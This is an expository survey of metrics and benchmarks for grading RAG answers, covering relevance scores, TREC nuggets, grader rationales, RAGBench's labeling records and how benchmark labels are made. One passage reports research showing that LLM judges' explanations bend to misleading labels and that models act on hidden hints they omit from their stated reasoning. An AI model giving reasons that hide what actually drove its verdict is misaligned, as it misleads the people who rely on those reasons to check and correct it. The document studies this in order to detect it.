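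Low relevance isn't always a fault either. The jacket retriever fetched the two passages the buyer needed, but it scored only 0.4 because it fetches whole passages and can't cut out the line about opening hours. If it had fetched only passage 2, relevance would have risen to 0.5, because one of that passage's two sentences is useful. Completeness would still be 1 if the answer gave the postage rule, but the buyer wouldn't learn how long they have to return the jacket.

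A model that already knows the subject can also score well on utilization without reading the retrieved documents, because the metric measures how far the answer overlaps with them. In a case study, Friel and colleagues ran 100 general-knowledge questions through 32 RAG systems, which differed in retriever, number of documents, generator and prompt. One of the four prompts contained only the question, so the generator never saw the documents, but GPT-4 still compared the answers with them. With a retriever that matched words and fetched two documents, GPT-4o's answers to this prompt scored 0.45 for utilization and 0.70 for completeness. The scores were lower, at 0.35 and 0.57, when GPT-4o received those documents with a long prompt telling it to admit gaps.

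### A share or a yes

The relevance grader in ARES, by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, gives a yes or no instead of measuring how much of a passage is relevant, so a passage with one useful sentence in fifty can pass just like one that is useful throughout.

The choice between a binary and a continuous score can change which system looks best. To test ARES, Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated RAG systems by mixing right passages with wrong ones. They made nine systems per dataset, with success rates from 70% to 90% in steps of 2.5 points, so the correct ranking was known in advance. Friel and colleagues later had GPT-4 label 500 examples from each simulated system and ranked the systems by each score. The binary score counted a context as relevant if any of it helped, and the continuous score was the relevance share from the formula above. They then compared each ranking with the correct one,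 using Kendall's tau.

| Dataset | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Google queries) | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several passages) | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia (conversations) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 1.0 | 0.77 |

Friel and colleagues attribute the difference to the length of the retrieved contexts. Suppose one retriever always finds a useful passage, but only one of the passage's ten sentences helps. Another finds a useful passage for 80% of questions, and one in four sentences in those passages helps. The first retriever has the higher binary score (1.0 versus 0.8) but the lower continuous score (0.1 versus 0.2).

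The correct ranking came from counting right and wrong passages, which favors a yes-or-no score, so the lower tau doesn't mean the continuous score is worse in general. A developer who wants to know whether the retriever finds anything useful should probably use the binary score, but one who pays for every token in the prompt may prefer the continuous score.

### Guessing the question from the answer

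Context relevance concerns the retriever's work. For answer relevance, Es and colleagues work backwards from the answer:

1. The grader reads the answer alone and writes *n* questions that it might be answering.
2. An embedding model turns each of these questions, and the real one, into a vector.
3. The score is the average cosine similarity between the real question *q* and the generated questions. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

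$$AR = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{sim}(q, q_i)$$

Ragas now generates three questions from each answer by default, according to *Response Relevancy*, a page of its documentation. The page gives the example of someone asking where France is and what its capital is. The answer "France is in western Europe" leads only to questions about location, which match half of what the person asked, so the score falls.

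A grader might write three questions from the jacket answer: "How long do I have to return a jacket, and who pays the postage?", "Who pays to return a faulty jacket?" and "When will my refund arrive?" If their similarities to the buyer's question were 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the score would be their average, 0.7. The unsupported refund claim would lower the score only because the buyer hadn't asked about refund times, so a true statement about refund times would also lower it.

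So the score can't detect false claims, and it may also miss other faults. "You pay the postage" and "You pay the postage unless it is faulty" both suggest the question "Who pays the postage?", so the score may not reflect the missing exception. A reply that only repeats the buyer's question could score close to 1. But a good short answer may score badly. The grader isn't given the real question, so from "Thirty days" it might generate "How long is April?"

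The score is also hard to interpret. In the Ragas documentation, a correct and direct answer to "When was the first super bowl?" scores 0.917. The missing 0.083 doesn't correspond to any fault in the answer, so a developer can't read 0.9 as "90% relevant" or apply one pass mark to every kind of question.

NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy*, a separate implementation of the metric, sets the score to 0 if the grader flags every attempt as noncommittal. This penalizes a chatbot that dodges the question, but it also gives 0 to "I don't know" when the documents don't contain the answer, which is the reply many developers want.

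Es and colleagues tested the method in 2023 on questions about 50 recent Wikipedia pages. For each question, they prompted ChatGPT to write an ordinary answer and an incomplete one, and human judges chose the more relevant of the two. Ragas matched the judges' choice 78% of the time, compared with 52% when ChatGPT was asked to score each answer from 0 to 10 and 40% when it was asked to pick the better one. Working backwards from the answer was clearly better than those simple prompts, but much stronger models have since replaced ChatGPT, and prompting a current one directly may well do better.

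### Grades for whole passages

Search engineers have graded passages for decades, usually on a scale with several steps. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *UMBRELA*, automated this with GPT-4o, reproducing a method that Microsoft had developed for Bing. The grader receives a query and one passage and chooses a grade:

- 0: the passage has nothing to do with the query.
- 1: it seems related but doesn't answer the query.
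- 2: it has some answer, but the answer is unclear or surrounded by other material.
- 3: it deals only with the query and contains the exact answer.

The prompt tells the grader to consider what the searcher probably wants, rate how well the passage matches that intent and how trustworthy the passage is, and then give a final grade without its reasoning. Because trustworthiness counts, the grade measures slightly more than relevance. *UMBRELA* found that the grader often disagreed with human judges about single passages, but its grades ranked search systems in nearly the same order as the human grades did. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) applied the same prompt to models outside the GPT-4 family, so an UMBRELA grade may now come from any of several models.

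On this scale, each of the jacket passages would probably get a 2. One gives the return window and the other the postage rule, and both contain other material. Together they answer the buyer fully, but neither can get a 3 because the grader scores each one separately.

TREC's 2025 RAG track had to grade passages for much longer questions, which it called narratives. In one, the person wants to know about the societal impact of sports, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and also about the effects of equipment, training and mindset. Language models split each narrative into *sub-narratives*, such as "Athlete compensation issues", and people reviewed the lists. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, describe a scale that counts how many of these a passage covers:

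| Grade | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 0 | Unrelated to the narrative |
| 1 | General information, but no sub-narrative |
| 2 | One sub-narrative |
| 3 | Two or three |
| 4 | Four or more |

Counting makes the grade easier to explain, since a judge can name the sub-narratives behind it, but it still requires judgment. One sample passage gets a 4 for covering business influence, athletes' pay, societal impact and "popularity of different sports". The closest match to the last one on the official list is "How equipment affects sport popularity", so a stricter judge might count only three and give the passage a 3.

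The automatic graders' prompt also includes a rule that isn't in the published scale. A passage loses one point if it has some irrelevant material and two if it has a lot. Another sample passage, about sport reflecting the values of society, gets a 2 for covering one sub-narrative, although it ends with an advertisement for an essay-writing service. A grader that followed the prompt would have given it a 1. Human judges and automatic graders may therefore disagree partly because they were following different rules.

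### Checking the answer for nuggets

Passage grades don't show whether the useful information reached the answer. To measure that, TREC uses *nuggets*, pieces of information that a good answer should contain. The method dates from 2003, when human judges wrote the nuggets and looked for them in each answer. It is slow: in the 2024 RAG track, writing the nuggets by hand took about 2.5 hours per question. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, automated the process with a tool called AutoNuggetizer:

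1. Collect the documents with a relevance grade of 1 or higher, from either human judges or UMBRELA.
2. GPT-4o works through them, building and revising a list of up to 30 nuggets of 1 to 12 words each.
3. GPT-4o labels each nugget *vital* if a good answer must include it, or *okay* if it is useful but not essential. The tool keeps the 20 most important.
4. GPT-4o reads an answer and decides whether it contains each nugget fully, partially or not at all. The wording doesn't have to match.

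The main score is *strict vital recall*. It ignores okay nuggets and gives no credit for partial matches:

$$V_{\text{strict}} = \frac{\text{vital nuggets fully present in the answer}}{\text{all vital nuggets}}$$

The 2025 track added *sub-narrative coverage*, the share of sub-narratives for which the answer fully contains at least one nugget. Upadhyay and colleagues' overview illustrates both scores with five nuggets from the sports narrative, shortened here.

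| Nugget | Importance | Sub-narrative | In the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athletes' pay is very unequal and controversial | Vital | Athlete compensation | Fully |
| International events foster national pride | Vital | Cultural influence | Partially |
| Business interests shape pay, media rights and management | Vital | Business influences | Partially |
| Sports foster community identity | Okay | Societal impact | Fully |
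| Leagues profit most from broadcasting, sponsors and merchandise | Okay | Business influences | Not at all |

On these five nuggets, strict vital recall is 1/3, or 0.33. If partial matches earned half a point, it would be 0.67. The answer covers two of the four sub-narratives, so coverage is 0.5. It covers societal impact only through an "okay" nugget, which doesn't count toward strict vital recall.

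For the jacket, the list would probably have the return window and the postage rule as vital nuggets, and the answer contains both in full. Strict vital recall is 1 if the sale rule is labeled "okay" and 2/3 if it is labeled "vital". With the "vital" label, the debatable sentence lowers this score as much as it lowered completeness in TRACe, even though the method is quite different.

But nuggets, unlike TRACe, can reveal information that the retriever missed, such as the page giving loyal customers 60 days. AutoNuggetizer draws its nuggets from relevant documents found by many systems. If another system had found the page, the 60-day rule could become a nugget, and the answer would lose credit for leaving it out.

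The quality of the list still depends on the relevance grades in step 1. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) compared human grades with UMBRELA's on 27 questions. On average, human judges gave 157 passages per question a grade of 1 or higher, while UMBRELA gave 225 passages such a grade. A fully automatic list therefore draws on more passages, including some that human judges would have rejected.

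Even good systems miss many nuggets. In the 2025 results that used human judges for this step, the top system touched on most parts of the narratives (sub-narrative coverage of 0.70) but fully stated fewer than half of the vital nuggets (strict vital recall of 0.39). The 400-word limit on answers may partly explain this.

*RAG-TESTER* (2026) notes that an answer can be faithful but incomplete, and the track produced an extreme case. A system called no-llm-refined had the highest citation precision of all the systems that human judges checked, at 0.84, so a benchmark that measured only support would have ranked it first. But it also had the lowest strict vital recall in the human results, at 0.06. Its sentences mostly matched their sources but contained little of what the person had asked for.

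### Why relevance is harder

Utilization is fairly easy to grade because the grader can compare the context with a given answer. Friel and colleagues argue that to grade relevance, the grader must first work out the answer and then decide which parts of the context lead to it. Suppose a buyer asks about returning a jacket, and one passage reads "Jackets count as outerwear" while another reads "Buyers may return outerwear within 45 days". The jacket passage doesn't mention returns, so the grader must combine the two passages to see that it is relevant.

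Friel and colleagues' results from 2024 fit this explanation. They measured how far each grader's scores were from the reference labels using root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight. GPT-3.5 had a larger error for relevance than for utilization on 11 of RAGBench's 12 datasets. Its average error across all 12 was 0.19 for relevance and 0.13 for utilization. The small DeBERTa grader, which had trained on RAGBench, did worse on relevance for ten datasets and equally well on the other two, with average errors of 0.18 for relevance and 0.12 for utilization.

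Part of this gap may arise because utilization was usually lower than relevance in the case study, and scores that cluster near zero leave less room for large errors. The labels may also contribute, since they came from GPT-4, which matched human judges less closely on relevance than on utilization.

The case study also suggests that relevance grades can be unstable. Relevance depends only on the question and the context, so systems with the same retriever and the same number of documents should get identical scores. With the word-matching retriever, the eight systems' scores instead ranged from 0.62 to 0.66 for two documents and from 0.43 to 0.49 for four. GPT-4 was told to ignore the answer when judging relevance, so either the answer influenced it anyway or its judgments varied between runs. The spread is small compared with the drop from fetching four documents instead of two, but it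 could easily hide a real difference between two similar retrievers.

Retrieval also makes relevance harder to score because a retriever picks passages that resemble the question, so nearly everything it returns looks relevant. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested commercial RAG products and examined their wrong answers, excluding questions planted to expose gaps in the documents. CustomGPT.ai gave 64 wrong answers out of 3,000, and 98% of the wrong answers cited sources. Gemini gave 70 wrong answers, all with retrieved text attached. Usually the text didn't settle the question, and the generator answered anyway. A grader that rewards similarity would pass many of those contexts.

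Relevance also depends on what the person wanted. One query in *UMBRELA* was about the daily life of Thai people, and a human judge gave the top grade to a passage describing the Thai flag. GPT-4o gave it 0, which seems right. Another query was for Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, and the passage explained a breathing mask that people wear during sleep. *UMBRELA* again favors GPT-4o's grade over the human one, since the passage doesn't define the term. But the passage might have been useful to someone trying to find out whether Medicare treats the mask as ventilation, and the query alone doesn't show whether that was the person's goal.

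People can agree about relevance when the choice is simple. To judge context relevance in Es and colleagues' 2023 test, two people chose between a page's introduction and the same text with less relevant sentences added, without having to decide exactly which sentences counted. They agreed about 95% of the time, the same as on faithfulness. Ragas matched their choices 95% of the time on faithfulness but only 70% on context relevance. It used ChatGPT to pick out the crucial sentences, and ChatGPT struggled to do this, especially in long contexts.

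Relevance is still hard to score, even with newer models. *ragR* (2026) compared Ragas-style scores with those of two human judges on three document collections. The scores broadly agreed, but the gaps were larger on context precision, a related score for how well the retriever puts useful passages first. In the 2025 TREC track, whose graders included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best automatic grader matched the human judges' grade on only 34% of passages.

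TREC writes down what a good answer needs, which lets people inspect and dispute those choices. But someone still has to decide what goes on the list. For a question about African rulers' part in the transatlantic slave trade, Pradeep and colleagues show five sample nuggets from an automatic list and five from a list that a human judge had edited. The automatic sample included wars to capture slaves and the exchange of slaves for firearms. The edited sample listed the sale of war captives, of criminals and of debtors as separate okay nuggets. The same answer fully matched two of the five automatic nuggets and one of the five edited ones.

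## What explanation must a grader give, and can it be trusted?

Anyone can read a TREC nugget list and dispute its items, but a reader can dispute a faithfulness grade this way only if the grader shows the basis for it. Graders differ widely in how much they show. Some return a single word, while RAGBench's labels list the context sentences that support each sentence of the answer.

### From one word to a map of the evidence

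The table shows what a grader that makes no mistakes might return for the jacket answer. The easiest formats to check are at the bottom.

| Format | Output for the jacket answer | What a reader must do to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare label | "Unsupported" | Grade the answer again from scratch |
| Label with a rationale | "Unsupported: the pages don't cover when refunds arrive" | Find the text that the rationale refers to |
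| Marked span | Highlighting on "the refund arrives within five days" | Search both passages for support for those words |
| Verdict for each claim | 30 days: supported. Postage: supported. Five days: unsupported | Search for support for each claim |
| Links between sentences | Sentence 1: passage 1, first sentence. Sentence 2: passage 2, first sentence, partial | Read the linked sentences, then search for the missing part |

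ARES and UMBRELA return labels without explanations. That is enough for ranking search systems, where few people will look at individual grades, but a developer can't tell from a label alone what to fix.

The most common addition to a score is a *rationale*, the grader's written reasons. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (Chhabra, Medrano and Verma, 2026) describes a grader for technical-support conversations at Dell. It scores each reply on eight measures, such as whether the reply corrupts a command or an error code, and briefly justifies each score. On 60 sampled replies, its verdicts on hallucination matched the majority view of two experts 88% of the time. The experts judged the replies, not the justifications, so the 88% doesn't show whether the justifications were good.

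*DICE*, by Liu, Ma and Qu, uses a grader that compares two systems' answers and returns A, B or a tie, with probabilities and a written trace of its reasoning. To rank eight systems without running all 28 pairings, DICE uses the Swiss system from chess tournaments, which cuts the number of comparisons by 42.9%. The grader agreed with human experts 85.7% of the time on a set of Chinese financial questions, but that figure again covers the verdicts, not the reasoning. The grader can also pick a winner when both answers are unfaithful, so a comparison can hide that problem.

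Marked spans show a reader where a fault is, but on their own they don't show what kind of fault it is. For the refund claim, a reader couldn't tell whether the passages leave out the refund time or give a different one. RAGTruth, a dataset of RAG answers, uses this format, and so does RAGBench's small DeBERTa grader.

*RAGVUE* (Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald, 2026) goes further and returns a verdict for each claim. In one call, a language model splits the answer into claims and labels each one as supported, partially hallucinated or fully hallucinated. Names, places, years and dates must match the context exactly, but the wording around them can differ. The score is the same ratio as in Ragas, so the jacket answer gets 2/3. Murugaraj and colleagues mention supporting snippets for completeness but not for faithfulness, so a reader who doubts a "supported" label may still have to find the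 passage.

RAGVUE also explains its other scores. It derives a short list of aspects from the question, which for the jacket would be the time limit and the postage, and checks both the context and the answer against that list. For answer relevance, it lists the parts of the answer that are missing or off topic. It can also run any score with several models and randomness settings, and report how far the results *s* agree:

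$$\text{calibration} = 1 - \left(\max_i s_i - \min_i s_i\right)$$

If three settings give the jacket answer scores of 0.67, 0.67 and 1, calibration is 0.67, and the reader can compare the three explanations to find where they disagree. Murugaraj and colleagues warn that high calibration doesn't guarantee a correct score, because all the judges may share a bias.

The evidence for RAGVUE is thin. Murugaraj and colleagues tested it against Ragas on 100 synthetic answers, five per question, ranging from ideal to hallucinated. One question was whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar, and one answer began "No, even though there is no strong supporting evidence". Ragas gave this answer 1 for faithfulness and RAGVUE gave it 0. RAGVUE's score looks right, but the experiment had no human judges to settle such cases.

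The experiment also barely tested verdicts on separate claims. RAGVUE's faithfulness scores had a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.492. That is the largest spread possible with that mean, so nearly every answer must have scored exactly 0 or 1. An answer that mixes supported and unsupported claims, like the jacket answer, would have scored in between.

### RAGBench's record, field by field

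To label RAGBench, Friel and colleagues had GPT-4 fill in a structured record for each answer. Every sentence has a key, so GPT-4 can point to it without copying it. In the jacket example, the three sentences of passage 1 would be 0a, 0b and 0c, the two sentences of passage 2 would be 1a and 1b, and the two sentences of the answer would be a and b. A correct record would look like this:

| Field | What it holds | Jacket record |
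|---|---|---|
| `relevance_explanation` | Which documents help to answer the question, and how | "0a gives the return window and 1a gives the postage rule." |
| `all_relevant_sentence_keys` | Every useful context sentence, whether or not the answer used it | 0a, 1a |
| `overall_supported_explanation` | An assessment of each claim, then of the whole answer | "0a supports the 30 days. 1a supports the postage rule. No sentence gives a refund time." |
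| `overall_supported` | True or false for the whole answer | False |
| `sentence_support_information` | One entry for each sentence of the answer | See the next table |
| `all_utilized_sentence_keys` | Every context sentence that the answer drew on | 0a, 1a |

Each entry in `sentence_support_information` has four fields of its own:

| Field | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| `response_sentence_key` | a | b |
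| `explanation` | "0a gives the same period." | "1a covers the postage, but no sentence covers the refund time." |
| `supporting_sentence_keys` | 0a | 1a |
| `fully_supported` | True | False |

The second entry makes part of the grade quick to check. A reader can open 1a, confirm the postage rule and see that the sentence doesn't mention refunds. Confirming that no other sentence gives a refund time takes longer, because the grader has no sentence to link to and the reader has to check them all. That is easy with five sentences, but one of RAGBench's sources consists of legal contracts of up to 11,000 tokens.

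The record also has no field for sentences that contradict the answer. If the answer gave buyers 90 days, the list of supporting sentences would be empty, as it would be if the passages mentioned no time limit. Only the free-text explanation could show that sentence 0a gives a different number.

Some sentences don't need a link. For these, GPT-4 can put one of four special values in `supporting_sentence_keys`:

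- `supported_without_sentence`: the documents support the sentence, but no particular part of them does. This value also covers admissions that information is missing, such as "The pages don't give a refund time."
- `general`: the sentence introduces, connects or sums up other material, as in "Here is how returns work."
- `well_known_fact`: the sentence correctly states common knowledge, as in "A week has seven days."
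- `numerical_reasoning`: the sentence does a calculation, as in "If the jacket arrives on 1 June, you have until 1 July."

These values avoid the problem Mohammadi found in Ragas, which penalized answers for admitting a gap. But two of them make the record weaker evidence. When GPT-4 enters `numerical_reasoning`, it doesn't have to list the sentence the numbers came from, so a reader checking the date has to find the 30-day rule again. `well_known_fact` accepts material from outside the context, which a strict "According to the source" test would reject.

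### Using repetition to catch mistakes

GPT-4 has to give the same judgment in more than one field of the record. If it marks the whole jacket answer as supported but lists no support for sentence b, at least one of those entries must be wrong. Friel and colleagues compared the fields automatically and sent conflicting records back to GPT-4 up to three times. Fewer than 2% still conflicted after that.

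Most of the remaining conflicts involved partly supported sentences, like sentence b. Friel and colleagues resolved them with the `fully_supported` field and treated every such sentence as a hallucination. They also corrected field names that GPT-4 had misspelled or invented.

This check can't catch a mistake that GPT-4 makes consistently. Suppose GPT-4 cited 0b, "Refunds go to the original card", as evidence for the five-day refund. It could then mark both sentence b and the whole answer as supported, and no fields would conflict. The link to 0b would still help, because a reader who opened it would see the error at once.

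The repeated judgments are also not independent. GPT-4 fills in the fields in order, so it has already judged the whole answer when it starts linking sentences, and it may choose links that fit that judgment. A record that becomes consistent only on the third retry is probably a hard case, but it looks the same as the others in the finished dataset.

Friel and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with human ones for adherence, relevance and utilization. They report no such comparison for the links, so it isn't known how often a listed sentence such as 1a supports the sentence beside it. The small grader they trained on RAGBench doesn't produce links, so its highlighting in the answer isn't connected to its highlighting in the context.

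### Does writing reasons make grades more accurate?

RAGBench's prompt puts each explanation before the verdict it explains. A language model writes from left to right, so the reasoning can influence the verdict only if it comes first. Having a model write out its reasoning before it answers, called *chain-of-thought* prompting, was a sensible precaution in 2024, but more recent tests of faithfulness graders found little benefit.

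Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, trained ClearCheck, a grader with 8 billion parameters that can either reason first or give its verdict immediately. They tested it on 1,590 statements, each paired with a document, and measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported statements. ClearCheck scored 83.8 out of 100 whether or not it reasoned first. When they trained a different base model in the same way, it scored slightly higher with immediate verdicts (82.8) than with reasoning first (81.9).

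Learning to reason may still have helped. Seo and colleagues trained ClearCheck on two responses to each example, one with reasoning and one without. A version trained only on the responses without reasoning scored 80.9, about three points lower. So it may be worth teaching a small grader to reason even if it later skips the reasoning to save time.

Prompted models show a similar pattern. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models including GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5.2 to write an explanation before the verdict, and reported "little to no effect" on accuracy. However, DeepSeek-V3.2's average macro F1 over 12 datasets was 84.4 with extended reasoning and 76.8 without it. Extended reasoning therefore seems to help some graders considerably, even though a short explanation for the reader adds little.

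These results seem to conflict with what Jacovi and colleagues found for FACTS Grounding, where GPT-4o caught many more of the faulty responses when it had to quote evidence. But that prompt also made GPT-4o judge every sentence separately, so the improvement may have come from dividing up the task, with the quotations adding little.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested the consistency of LLM judges rather than their accuracy. One measure was whether a judge gave the higher score to the same answer it preferred in a direct comparison. Most judges became less consistent when prompted not to give a rationale. On the harder comparisons, weaker models often got much worse, while a few of the strongest stayed about the same or improved slightly.

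None of this suggests that asking for reasons harms accuracy much, though it does take extra time and tokens. Whether a developer should ask for reasons depends mainly on how useful they are to the people who read them.

### Right verdicts without the right reason

A grader could correctly fail the jacket answer but give a false reason, such as "the passages don't mention postage". A benchmark that compares only labels would count this as a success. Even RAGBench's sentence labels wouldn't expose the error, because the postage rule and the refund time are in the same sentence.

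*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) measured how often a correct verdict comes with a useful reason. GPT-4o took exam and quiz questions with known answers, expanded each right answer into a short explanation, then wrote a flawed version with one planted error: an invented fact, reversed logic, an overclaim or an omission. Seven models chose between the two versions and gave a brief rationale. When a model chose correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether the rationale identified the relevant error or point of comparison, or only restated the choice.

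On a subset of hard items, 83.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's rationales passed this check, but only 44.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's did. So for more than half of Flash's correct choices, the rationale would not have shown a reader what was wrong with the other answer.

That figure probably overstates the problem in ordinary use, because the subset contained only items that at least one of the seven models got wrong. Some of the correct choices were probably lucky guesses, since there were only two options. A rationale could also fail the check for being vague, even if nothing in it was false. Still, two models from the same family differed by almost 40 percentage points on a quality that label accuracy doesn't measure.

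Locating an error is harder than noticing that one exists. *C2-Faith* (2026) gave three models chains of reasoning with a deliberately altered step. The models flagged 88% to 94% of the altered chains, but o4-mini, the best at locating errors, named the exact step in only 68%. The models also flagged 40% to 55% of the chains that had no error, so a flag was weak evidence of an error. RAG answers may be easier to grade, since a grader can usually check one claim without working through the others.

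### Scoring the explanations

Si and colleagues built their grader, FaithLens, to produce good explanations as well as good verdicts. It reads a document and a claim, then writes its reasoning, a shorter explanation for the reader, and a verdict. Its training had two stages:

1. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for each training example. Si and colleagues discarded examples with a wrong verdict. They also discarded explanations that didn't make the model they were about to train more confident in the right label, and removed examples that added little variety.
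2. FaithLens practiced on new examples and earned one point each for a correct verdict, a useful explanation and the right format. To decide whether an explanation was useful, Si and colleagues gave it to a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, along with the document and the claim. The explanation earned its point if the weaker model then gave the right label.

Removing the reward point for explanations lowered their quality score from 90.4 to 84.7 out of 100 but lowered average macro F1 only from 86.4 to 85.7, so the reward mostly improved the explanations.

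But it rewards any explanation that leads to the right verdict, even a false one. "The refund claim is unsupported because passage 1 gives ten days" would lead most readers to the correct label, although passage 1 gives no refund time. Stating the verdict alone might sometimes be enough to earn the point.

The quality scores have a similar weakness. GPT-4.1 rated the explanations for readability, helpfulness and informativeness, not accuracy. It rated only explanations of correct verdicts, so the scores leave out explanations of wrong verdicts, which are the most likely to mislead a reader.

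Si and colleagues also had people compare explanations from FaithLens and GPT-4o on 120 samples. People found FaithLens more informative in 47% of cases and GPT-4o in 12%, and the result for helpfulness was similar. GPT-4o was slightly ahead on readability, though most of those comparisons were ties. The two models ranked in the same order on all three qualities when GPT-4.1 scored them.

Models' ratings of reasoning don't always match people's closely. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared how three models and three human judges rated legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases. The models' ratings correlated only weakly with the human consensus. GPT-5.5 had the highest correlation, 0.33, where 1 is perfect, and the lowest was 0.16. Agreement among the human judges was also low, barely above chance when they rated how comprehensive the reasoning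 was.

The same models' labels matched people's 96% to 98% of the time when the label was simply whether something occurred. This was a small study in a different field, but it suggests that a narrow question such as "Does 1a give a refund time?" may test an explanation better than a score for overall quality.

### Evidence for a grade, and accounts of how the grader decided

An explanation can include statements about the text and statements about why the grader gave the grade. A reader can check a statement about the text, such as "Sentence 0a supports the 30 days," by reading sentence 0a, however the grader arrived at it. Nothing in the passages can confirm a statement about the grader's reasons, such as "I failed this answer because of the refund claim." A reader who only wants to know whether one grade is right can ignore the grader's stated reasons, but a developer who wants to predict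 future grades needs to know what actually influences them.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether judges' explanations respond to things that shouldn't matter. A judge compared two summaries of the same document, one by a language model and one by an older program that extracts sentences. The summaries stayed the same while the labels on them changed:

- *Blind*: no labels.
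- *Truth*: labels showing which kind of system wrote each summary.
- *Flip*: the same labels, swapped.
- *Placebo*: an official-looking badge that carries no information.
- *Reveal-After*: swapped labels first, then the correct ones.

Tapwal and colleagues then looked at cases in which the judge gave the same verdict with swapped labels as with none. They turned the two explanations into vectors, *e*, and measured how far apart they were:

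$$\text{drift} = \frac{1 - \cos(e_{\text{flip}}, e_{\text{blind}})}{2}$$

Drift is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions. Some drift is likely between any two runs, since a judge may word the same reasons differently. So a separate measure recorded whether the explanation had moved towards language that fit the false label. If it had, the explanation reflected more than the summaries, because the judge had either taken the label into account or adjusted its reasons to suit it.

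Tapwal and colleagues found that labels and badges substantially influenced explanations across 1,000 summaries. They connect this finding to earlier work, including experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which models used a hidden hint to answer a question but left it out of their stated reasoning.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), however, argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint. It also notes that a model may repeat a hint while relying on its own reasoning, or mention the hint only to reject it. So searching a rationale for a suspicious cue is a poor way to find out whether the cue affected the verdict. A more direct test is to change the cue and see whether the verdict changes, as Tapwal and colleagues also did.

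Their remedy was to make the judge record its evidence before scoring. It first writes notes on each summary, citing parts of the source, and can't change them afterwards. It then scores the summaries from those notes alone and finally ranks them. Tapwal and colleagues report that this made both verdicts and explanations much less sensitive to the labels. A misleading label could still affect which passages the judge cites in its notes, but a reader can check those citations.

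In RAGBench, GPT-4 assesses the claims in free text and gives its verdict on the whole answer before it lists the supporting sentences. Asking for the sentences first would be a small change to the prompt, and the results on summaries suggest that it is worth testing on RAG answers.

### Do reasons help people correct grades?

The best evidence comes from Seo and colleagues' search for labeling errors. They ran four graders on 1,749 statements from 14 fact-checking datasets and kept the cases in which at least one grader disagreed with the dataset's label. Three automatic judges then examined the graders' rationales. One checked whether the rationale covered every important part of the statement, another whether it led logically to the verdict, and the third whether each step was sound. People reviewed the 344 cases in which the rationales passed all three checks.

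| What people concluded | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's label was wrong | 117 | 34% |
| The grader was wrong | 68 | 20% |
| The case was ambiguous | 159 | 46% |

The rationales were clearly useful for finding bad labels, and they could also show why a case was disputed. For example, one grader passed a statement about the "Red Devils" although the document mentioned only "United". Its rationale was that both names refer to the football club Manchester United. The verdict alone would not have shown that the disagreement was about whether a grader may use knowledge from outside the document.

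But a convincing rationale did not guarantee a correct grade. In the 68 cases where the grader was wrong, its rationale had still passed all three automatic checks. In almost half of these cases, the grader overlooked a detail in the statement, which the coverage check should have caught. In another 37%, it misread the evidence.

The review was also slow and difficult. Each case took about four minutes on average, and the two people who reviewed it initially agreed only 52% of the time. All the reviewers saw a rationale, so the results can't show whether they corrected more grades than they would have with the verdict alone, or whether fluent but mistaken reasoning persuaded some of them. Si and colleagues don't answer this either, because they asked people which explanation they preferred and didn't measure whether the explanations helped them spot a wrong grade.

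## Where do the benchmarks' own labels come from, and how sound are they?

A wrong reference label counts against a grader that judged the answer correctly. Seo and colleagues found many such labels in their review of fact-checking datasets. For RAG benchmarks, the risk of wrong labels depends on who assigned them, what rules they followed and how often they agreed.

### Six benchmarks compared

GPT-4 labeled RAGBench, while people labeled the other five benchmarks in the table below. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used paid annotators with degrees in English, communications or related fields to mark the exact words that lacked support. *DelucionQA* (Sadat, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) used crowd workers to label answers that ChatGPT had written from a Jeep manual. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) covers summaries, and most of its annotators were specialists in detecting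 unsupported text. In *GaRAGe* (Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), people labeled the retrieved passages. The newest benchmark, TRIVIA+, comes from *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026).

| Benchmark | Text | Size | Who labeled it | Unit | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGBench | Answers to questions from 12 datasets, mostly by GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku | About 100,000 | GPT-4 | Sentence | Relevant, used, supported |
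| RAGTruth | Answers, business overviews and news summaries by six models | 17,790 | Paid annotators, two per text | Span of words | Conflict or baseless information, each evident or subtle |
| DelucionQA | ChatGPT's answers about one car | 2,038 | Crowd workers, three per answer | Sentence | Supported, conflicted, neither |
| FaithBench | Summaries by ten models | 660 | 11 people, two or three per summary | Span of words | Unwanted, benign, questionable |
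| GaRAGe | Retrieved passages | Over 35,000 | People | Passage | Relevant, related, outdated, unknown |
| TRIVIA+ | Answers by three models to questions from five datasets | 3,224 | 18 trained people, up to six votes per sentence | Sentence | Supported, contradicted, not mentioned, supplementary |

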